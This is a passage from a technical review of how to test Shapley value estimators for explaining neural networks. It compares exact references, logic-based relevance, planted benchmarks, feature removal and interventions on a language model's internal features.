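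The stable and unstable results fit the first premise. The accuracy of KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP depends on how far v is from a linear function, so a change in v tends to affect both. The accuracy of TreeMSR depends on how far v is from a sum of trees, which can be small when the distance from a linear function is large, or the reverse. I would generally expect the ranking of two estimators to carry over more reliably when both fail for the same reason.

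This comparison extends the number of players, but the networks have at most 192 hidden neurons, so it is no evidence about large networks. Repeating it would take less compute than it appears. With a single baseline, Auto has 34 million coalitions and Steel has 134 million. At a million runs a second, plain enumeration would take about 34 seconds per input for Auto and just over two minutes for Steel, and would give exact values for Steel as well.

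#### Accuracy within the memory of one graphics card

In a second experiment, Boetius and colleagues tested how accurate an estimator can get on given hardware. They used the marginal value function with 100 background rows on Mushroom, Default and Auto. They increased the number of samples until each estimator filled the card's 48 gigabytes of memory, repeated every setting 100 times, and recorded the largest error of any feature. KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP, LinearMSR and TreeMSR did not match the accuracy of Verified SHAP within that memory limit.

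The limit applies to a single run, but a tester can average several. On Auto, 100 KernelSHAP runs at the largest size took 351 seconds, or about 3.5 seconds each. KernelSHAP could finish about 90 runs in the 316 seconds Verified SHAP took to compute exact values. Averaging them would cut the random error by a factor of about 9.5, though it wouldn't reduce any bias. The experiment therefore shows what one run of these programs can achieve on this card, and a comparison at equal running time would be fairer to the estimators.

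### Why tree models can flatter tree-based estimators

With a single baseline, the value function of a decision tree is itself a decision tree. The loan example from earlier shows why. At each split, the applicant and the baseline either go the same way, in which case the split has no effect, or go different ways, in which case the result depends only on whether the coalition keeps that feature. The tree then becomes:

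- Income left out: 10.
- Income and debt kept: 90.
- Income kept, debt left out, age kept: 30.
- Income kept, debt and age left out: 60.

A surrogate made of trees can reproduce this function exactly. Then v − g is zero for every coalition and TreeMSR has no error, whereas a linear surrogate would still miss the interactions. A random forest's value function is an average of such trees, so a tree surrogate can also represent it exactly, though learning it takes more samples. A tree surrogate of manageable size usually can't reproduce a neural network's value function exactly.

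Witter and colleagues' tests can't show how large this advantage is. They switched from networks to forests at 30 features, so the number of players and the type of model changed together. If TreeMSR does well on NHANES, which has 79 features, that could be because the method works well with many players or because the model is a forest.

Fumagalli and colleagues' tree-based estimator beat LeverageSHAP on both networks, and its two losses were on tree models. Using a tree model as the reference therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for a tree-based estimator. One possible reason is that, with 50 background rows, the value function v averages over 50 versions of every tree in the model. That average is much harder to learn from a few thousand coalitions than the single version in the loan example. This might also help explain why the two tests gave conflicting results on the breast cancer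 data, but nobody has tested it.

A tester can measure the advantage by training a forest and a network on the same table, then using the same players, input and baseline for both. With up to about 20 features, enumeration gives exact values for both models. If the tree-based estimator's lead over LeverageSHAP is smaller on the network than on the forest across many inputs, the forest test overstated that lead.

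### Which networks get a certified reference

Certified bounds avoid the problem of testing on trees, but they may introduce a different selection effect. This is an inference, not a finding by Boetius and colleagues. A benchmark built only from networks that Verified SHAP bounded tightly would leave out the HepatitisC, Lung Cancer and Online News networks, whose bounds stayed loose. If networks that are hard to bound are also hard for estimators, the benchmark would make estimators look more accurate than they are.

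The effect may differ between estimators. When Verified SHAP finishes, its branches form a decision tree in which each split separates coalitions that include a certain player from those that don't, and v is constant on each final branch. If there are few branches, v is a small decision tree, which TreeMSR's surrogate can learn. References that are certified early could therefore favour tree-based estimators, as forests do. This advantage should fade when the algorithm has to split almost down to single coalitions.

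A tester could check one of the three failures directly. HepatitisC has 28 features, and enumerating its 268 million coalitions with a single baseline would take about four and a half minutes per input at a million runs a second. The tester could then compare the estimators' errors on this network with their errors on the networks that Verified SHAP completed. Lung Cancer and Online News have too many features to enumerate, but permutation sampling can still measure how much each feature's marginal contributions vary. If they vary more, relative to the scores, than they do on the completed networks, then the completed networks were easier.

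### Language models with hundreds of inputs

The gap is widest for language models. A question about a long document can involve hundreds or thousands of words or sentences, while the language network in the table above has exact values for only 14 players. None of the exact methods described earlier can handle hundreds of players on an ordinary language model.

Two methods from 2025, SPEX and ProxySPEX, were nevertheless built for this setting. SPEX looks for a sparse set of Fourier terms that describes v. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees, then extracts the strongest terms from them. According to Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP at budgets of up to five evaluations per player, but less accurate at moderate and larger budgets.

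That crossover matters because testers have to use small budgets on large models. With 1,000 players and one second per run, five evaluations per player take 83 minutes for one input, while 100 per player take 28 hours. Many of the clearest results with exact references come from higher budgets. The main tests of TreeMSR start at ten evaluations per player, and below ten OddSHAP returns the scores of its fitted trees. An estimator that beats others at 100 evaluations per player may have no advantage at a budget that is practical for a language model.

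Without exact values, a common substitute is to score predictions. SPEX and ProxySPEX produce a function g that approximates v, so a tester can run the model on new coalitions and check how well g predicts the outputs. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average output. It works at any scale, but it can rank explanations in the wrong order. Take the neuron v = max(0, 2a + b + c − 2), with exact scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and two approximations:

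| Approximation g | R² over all eight coalitions | Shapley values of g |
|---|---|---|
| a + 0.5b + 0.5c | 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 if a is kept with b, c or both, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |

The first approximation has exactly the right Shapley values and predicts poorly. The second predicts much better, but all three of its scores are a third too low. This mismatch arises partly because R² counts errors in the even part of v, which doesn't affect Shapley values. A high R² shows that g describes the model's behaviour on masked inputs, which may be useful in itself, but it doesn't measure the error in the scores.

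A better check is to estimate reference values for some of the players by permutation sampling, one player at a time, with two model runs per sample. With 50 players chosen at random and 200 samples each, this takes 20,000 runs, or about five and a half hours at one second per run. Each reference value has a standard error of about 7 per cent of the standard deviation of that player's marginal contributions. After correcting for this noise, the tester can use the average squared error over the 50 players to estimate the average over all 1,000. If only a handful of players matter, a random choice may miss them, so the tester should also include the highest-scoring players and report their errors separately.

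### A test of transfer

A more systematic approach is to increase one kind of size at a time and check whether the ranking of estimators stays the same. The inputs, output, value function and number of evaluations per player should stay the same from one step to the next, except where the step itself changes them.

1. To add players without changing the type of interaction, use invented games. Keep three players in every set and the same number of sets per player, and go from 20 players to 200 and 2,000. Then cut the inputs of a real network into 14, 16, 18 and 20 pieces and enumerate. The second test is more realistic, but finer pieces can also change the interactions.
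2. To add parameters, take models of increasing size from one family, trained on the same data, and explain the same inputs with the same 14 players. With a single baseline and 30 inputs, each model needs 491,520 runs, which take 82 minutes at 100 runs a second. The task should be hard enough that the larger models perform better, or they may all compute nearly the same function.
3. To strengthen the interactions, return to invented games with a fixed number of players and raise the size of the sets from two to three, five and ten.

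Enumeration also lets the tester compare the interactions in different models. Once the tester has stored v for every coalition, a standard transform gives all the Fourier coefficients without further model runs. A useful summary is the share of the odd part's squared coefficients that belongs to interactions among three or more players. Paired regression is exact on the neuron with threshold 2, where this share is zero, but not on the neuron with threshold 3, where it is one quarter. If the share rises with model size, a ranking from the smaller models is less trustworthy.

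The tester should compare the sizes of the estimators' errors as well as their ranking. Suppose estimator B's error is 3.0 times estimator A's on the smallest model, 2.2 times on the next and 1.6 times on the largest. A is more accurate at all three sizes, but if the trend continues, B will overtake it two steps later. The report should therefore give the ratio at each step and the range tested, for example 14 to 20 players, 10 million to 1 billion parameters and 50 evaluations per player. A claim about a model outside that range is an extrapolation, even if the ranking was the same throughout the range.

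## What agreement with an exact value does not show

Matching a network's exact Shapley values shows only that an estimator is accurate. The values themselves can still give users a wrong idea of why the network made its prediction. To test whether Shapley values are good explanations, researchers have compared them with logical definitions of relevance, built models whose workings they know, removed features, and intervened inside trained models.

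### The highest score for an irrelevant feature

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

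One of their classifiers has four features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 0 when (x₂, x₃, x₄) is (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 1), and 1 otherwise. The input to explain is (0, 0, 0, 1), for which the output is 1.

Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0, 0 and 1 guarantees this output for either value of x₁. Leaving any of the three free allows one of the exceptions, even if x₁ stays fixed at 0, so {2, 3, 4} is the only minimal sufficient set. Features 2, 3 and 4 are therefore relevant, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

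For the Shapley values, v(S) is the average output when the features outside S take every combination of values equally often. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions coincide. Adding x₁ changes v as follows:

| Other features kept | v without x₁ | v with x₁ | Change | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13/16 | 5/8 | −3/16 | 1/4 |
| any one | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
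| any two | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum gives feature 1 a score of −11/64, or about −0.172. The other three features are interchangeable at this input and get about 0.120 each. Ranking the features by absolute score would therefore put feature 1 first, even though it is the only irrelevant one.

A relevant feature can also score zero. In another of their classifiers, the output equals x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), features 1 and 2 form a minimal sufficient set, so feature 1 is relevant. But adding x₁ raises v by 1/4 when only x₂ is kept and lowers it by 1/4 when only x₃ is kept. These changes cancel, and x₁ has no effect on v in the remaining cases.

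To see how often such cases occur, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four binary features. In 62 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. Across all pairs of a function and an input, the share was 10 per cent. In models trained on six small public datasets, it happened for 3 to 59 per cent of inputs. In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that misleading cases exist for every number of features above two or three. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are in trained neural networks.

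### SHAP's rankings against exact rankings

In the same experiments, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the output of the shap software with exact values. They trained decision trees on the six datasets, which have 6 to 10 binary features, and converted the trees into logic circuits for which an efficient exact algorithm exists. On the 3,200 inputs, the software never reproduced the exact values. It put the features in the right order for only 113 inputs (3.5 per cent), all from two of the six datasets. For almost 30 per cent of inputs, more than eight pairs of features were in the wrong order, out of at most 45 pairs.

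These figures are poor, but it's hard to say which estimator produced them because the main text gives the software package but not the algorithm. A single swapped pair also counts as a failure, which is a strict standard when several features have equal or nearly equal values. Part of the disagreement may come from the value function, because the software averaged over a random sample of inputs, while the exact values were computed by averaging over all of them. Even an error-free calculation on a sample can give different values to features that tie in the full average.

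### Is the value function at fault, or the definition of relevance?

Létoffé and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem may be the value function rather than Shapley's formula. For the four-feature classifier, if we set v(S) to 1 when S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, only coalitions that contain features 2, 3 and 4 have value 1. This makes v a unanimity game, so those three features each get a Shapley value of 1/3 and feature 1 gets zero.

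The same change works for any classifier. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Adding an irrelevant feature also never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so its score is always zero. Adding a relevant feature makes at least one insufficient set sufficient, so its score is always positive.

The new value function is harder to compute, because a guarantee has to cover every combination of the missing features. For the type of circuit in these experiments, computing exact Shapley values under the averaging v takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore conclude that no version of the Shapley value that respects relevance is likely to be efficient to compute for these circuits. The new v is also all-or-nothing, so a coalition that secures the prediction in all but one of a million cases has the same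 value as the empty coalition.

Another reply is that what counts as "relevant" depends on the definition chosen. Feature 1 of the four-feature classifier is irrelevant at this input, but the model uses it, since changing x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output for three of the eight combinations of the other features. Setting x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so learning that x₁ = 0 lowers the average output from 13/16 to 5/8. The negative score correctly describes this effect. Much of the confusion comes from using "importance" for both the logical definition and the average. A loan applicant who wants to know which facts secured the approval needs the logical definition, while a developer who wants to know which values pushed the output up or down needs the average.

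None of this affects the test of an estimator. Under the averaging value function, the correct value for feature 1 is −0.172, so an estimator that returns zero for it is wrong.

### Why designing the data is not enough

A planted reference is supposed to avoid such disputes, because the researchers decide in advance which features matter. The usual method is to design a dataset and train a network on it, but the network can reach perfect accuracy without using all the planted features.

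Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that a planted reference can differ from what a trained network uses. Their training set had two images, one with a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other with a circle in each of these places. The trained network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the objects near the edge, but its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, when shown only the central objects. An attribution method that gave the central object no credit would have been right about this network but wrong according to the planted reference. A training set of two images is an extreme case, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

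The same ambiguity affects a larger test in *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of small tests for attribution methods. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained networks to name the shape, with every combination of shape and background equally common. DeepLIFT put 94 per cent of its attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 71 per cent for a vision transformer. The planted reference can't show whether the transformer really uses the background more, as Lee and colleagues suspect, or DeepLIFT is less accurate on the transformer.

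#### Designing the network as well

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. In the main test, each image contains patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network must name the colour with the most pixels. The network's first layers detect exact colour values using rectified linear units. For a whole number x, max(0, x − i) − max(0, x − i − 1) equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for i = N from the result for i = N − 1 gives 1 when x = N and 0 otherwise. Applying this check to the red, green and blue values identifies a colour, and later layers count its pixels. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

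The count for each colour is an additive function of the pixels. With the background colour as the baseline, the exact Shapley value for a colour's count is therefore 1 for each pixel of that colour and 0 for every other pixel. A final step converts the counts into probabilities, so pixels of other colours lower the probability of the chosen colour.

To pass, a method had to score at least 0.5 on a measure that combines how much of its attribution falls on the right pixels with how fully it covers them. DeepSHAP passed when the test ignored the sign of the scores, but failed when the test checked positive and negative contributions separately. Integrated gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input, passed when the baseline was the true background colour. It failed with a black baseline, although the background was a very dark grey (20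 out of 255 for red, green and blue). More computation wouldn't have fixed that failure, because the method was wrongly specified.

#### When the planted reference disagrees with the exact value

Lee and colleagues also pair artificial data with hand-built networks, each designed to isolate one kind of behaviour. The table gives mean squared errors against their planted scores for three of these networks:

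| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |

The weighted sum is an additive model with known terms, so the planted and exact references agree under the baseline and marginal value functions. A method that fails on this model has a serious fault, but even a poor sampler can pass easily.

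When features interact, exact reference values can disagree. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a switch is off and 3 when it is on. The input has x = 1 with the switch on, and the baseline sets both to zero. The coalition values are 0 for neither, 1 for x alone, 0 for the switch alone and 3 for both. The exact Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for the switch. But Lee and colleagues compute their planted scores by removing features in one fixed order, x first and the switch second. This gives 3 for x and 0 for the switch, so an error-free Shapley estimator would fail this test.

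In the conflict network, one feature can cancel another's effect. If the cancelled effect is e, the planted scores are e and −e, while the exact Shapley values are e/2 and −e/2. Integrated gradients gives both features zero, so its errors are twice those of the exact Shapley values, and its squared error of 0.175 is four times theirs. Exact Shapley values would therefore score about 0.044. By this calculation, most of permutation sampling's 0.055 comes from the choice of reference. KernelSHAP's 0.470 is so much higher that it must include a large estimation error.

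These small tests also help find mistakes in code. On a network where some inputs can't affect the prediction, DeepLIFT as implemented in the Captum library had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied to the wrong output. When the step was applied to the correct output, the error was zero.

For text, they fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed one-token response whenever a rare trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions, and both responded to the trigger every time in their tests. They trained the second version more aggressively, and its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from about 50 per cent to 8 per cent. On a measure that rises with the credit given to the trigger word, permutation sampling scored 0.057 on the first version and 0.669 on the second, and KernelSHAP scored 0.013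 and 0.135. Knowing that a word triggers the response is evidently not enough to predict how large its score should be.

#### Forcing a trained network to use a feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, keep ordinary training but change the labels of real photographs. Their method has three steps:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign the labels at random, so that nothing in the original picture predicts the label.
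2. Alter part of every image that has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region.
3. Train a network, and keep it only if its accuracy on new images is far above 50 per cent, which it can't achieve without using the alteration.

Of 100 trained networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95 per cent. At that accuracy, nearly all the attribution should fall in the area that the alteration can affect. SHAP did best of the five methods, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution there when that area covered 40 per cent of the image. Random scores would have placed 40 per cent there.

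This design guarantees that the network uses the altered area, but not that it ignores everything else. A network with 95 per cent accuracy may still react slightly to the rest of the picture. The missing 31 per cent could therefore come from the estimator, the way it replaces missing pixels, or the network itself. Exact values for the same networks would help separate these causes.

### Removing features, with and without retraining

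Removal tests need no planted reference, so they work on any model. The tester removes the features with the highest scores first and measures how quickly the output changes. But the result also depends on how the features interact. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, and both are present, removing the first changes nothing. Zhou and colleagues point out that this feature would look useless in the test, although each feature's exact Shapley value is 1/2.

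Removal also produces inputs unlike any the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues measured this by building a second version of their colour-counting network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. For each version, they ranked attribution methods by three removal tests and compared the rankings with the one from the planted reference. A correlation of 1 means the same order:

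| Test | Normal network | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: restore the highest-scoring pixels first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove the highest-scoring pixels first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N: remove random sets of pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Even on the normal network, the insertion and deletion rankings agreed only moderately with the planted ranking. On the other version, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the planted one.

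As a remedy, Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, train a new network on what remains and measure the loss of accuracy. The altered images are no longer unfamiliar to the network being tested, but that network is a different one and may use different features. In the earlier example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two features always match, giving all the credit to feature 1 is correct for the original model. After feature 1 is removed, a new model can predict just as well from feature 2, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct attribution fails the test. Removal with retraining measures whether the remaining data contains the same information, which is useful for choosing what data to collect but doesn't show what the original model used.

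### Intervening on a language model's internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed's *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of changing internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The list for layer 7 had 32,768 features.

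Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a network with 32 hidden units. They then used SHAP to explain the probes' outputs. For the comparison, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model towards predicting "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

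The linear case does use exact values, from the formula for linear models: a feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average over the background rows, here 100 sentences. For the small network, they used DeepSHAP, which is an approximation. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects over 116 features:

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
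|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| DeepSHAP, small network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

Only the values 0.26, 0.41 and 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The first row has no estimation error, so a better estimator could not improve it.

The match is weak partly because the scores and the interventions concern different models. The Shapley values are exact for the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. A feature can help the probe because it correlates with positive reviews, even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between the two words.

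Another likely reason is that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed score over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, the formula reduces this mean to the weight times the difference between the feature's average in those sentences and its average in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the sign of this difference is largely due to chance. When the difference is negative, the mean score has the opposite sign from the weight, which would explain why the plain weights predicted direction much better.

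Scores for single sentences avoid this problem, but they still matched the effects of switching features off only weakly. In a test that switched off active features one at a time in 100 sentences, the exact scores had an average correlation of 0.20 with the size of the effect and 0.14 with its direction.

They also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change in sentiment. When they added a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, the exact scores ranked a feature affected by the edit above an unaffected one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52 per cent, close to chance. They suggest this is because a deletion makes small changes to many features. The formula may also explain the result, because a feature that the deleted word had activated is now zero, as it is in most background sentences, so its score is small.

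In the small network, scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, although all three matched the measured effects weakly. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The exact correlations may not hold elsewhere, because the study covers one small language model, one layer and one task, and none of its results from smaller sets of 20 features remained significant after correction.

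### Combining the tests

Each kind of test is suited to a different question:

| Test | Question | Main cause of misleading results |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reference | Does the estimator compute the stated Shapley values? | A different value function in the reference |
| Logical relevance | Does a feature help to guarantee this prediction? | Rare exceptions count as much as common ones |
| Planted data and network | Do the scores identify the features the model uses? | Planted scores that divide interactions differently |
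| Planted data only | Do the scores match the designer's expectations? | A network that learned something else |
| Relabelled data | Does the credit fall in an area the model must use? | Some use of other areas |
| Removal | Does the output change without the top features? | Redundant features and unfamiliar inputs |
| Removal with retraining | Does the remaining data carry the same information? | A new model that uses other features |
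| Intervention | Does changing a feature change the model's behaviour? | Scores that explain a different model or output |

An exact reference is most useful in combination with a planted one on the same model. The gap between an estimate and a planted score then splits into two parts:

estimate − planted = (estimate − exact) + (exact − planted)

In the example with the switch, the planted score for x is 3 and the exact value is 2. If an estimator returns 2.1, its result is 0.9 below the planted score. The estimator's own error is 0.1 above the exact value, and the planted score is 1 higher than the exact value because the two are defined differently. Many of the networks in *XAI-Units* have ten features, so computing their exact baseline values takes 1,024 evaluations per input.

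A tester can then proceed in this order:

1. Check the estimator against exact values.
2. Compute exact values for hand-built networks and compare them with the planted features. If they disagree, decide whether the value function suits the purpose of the explanation.
3. On the model that users want explained, change some features with high scores and some with low scores, and measure the effect on the same output that the scores explain. Change features in pairs as well as singly, because redundant features can hide each other's effects.

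If the estimator passes the first step but its scores fail the third, more samples won't help. The tester should check that the scores and the intervention use the same model, output and replacement values, and then consider a different value function or a different choice of players.
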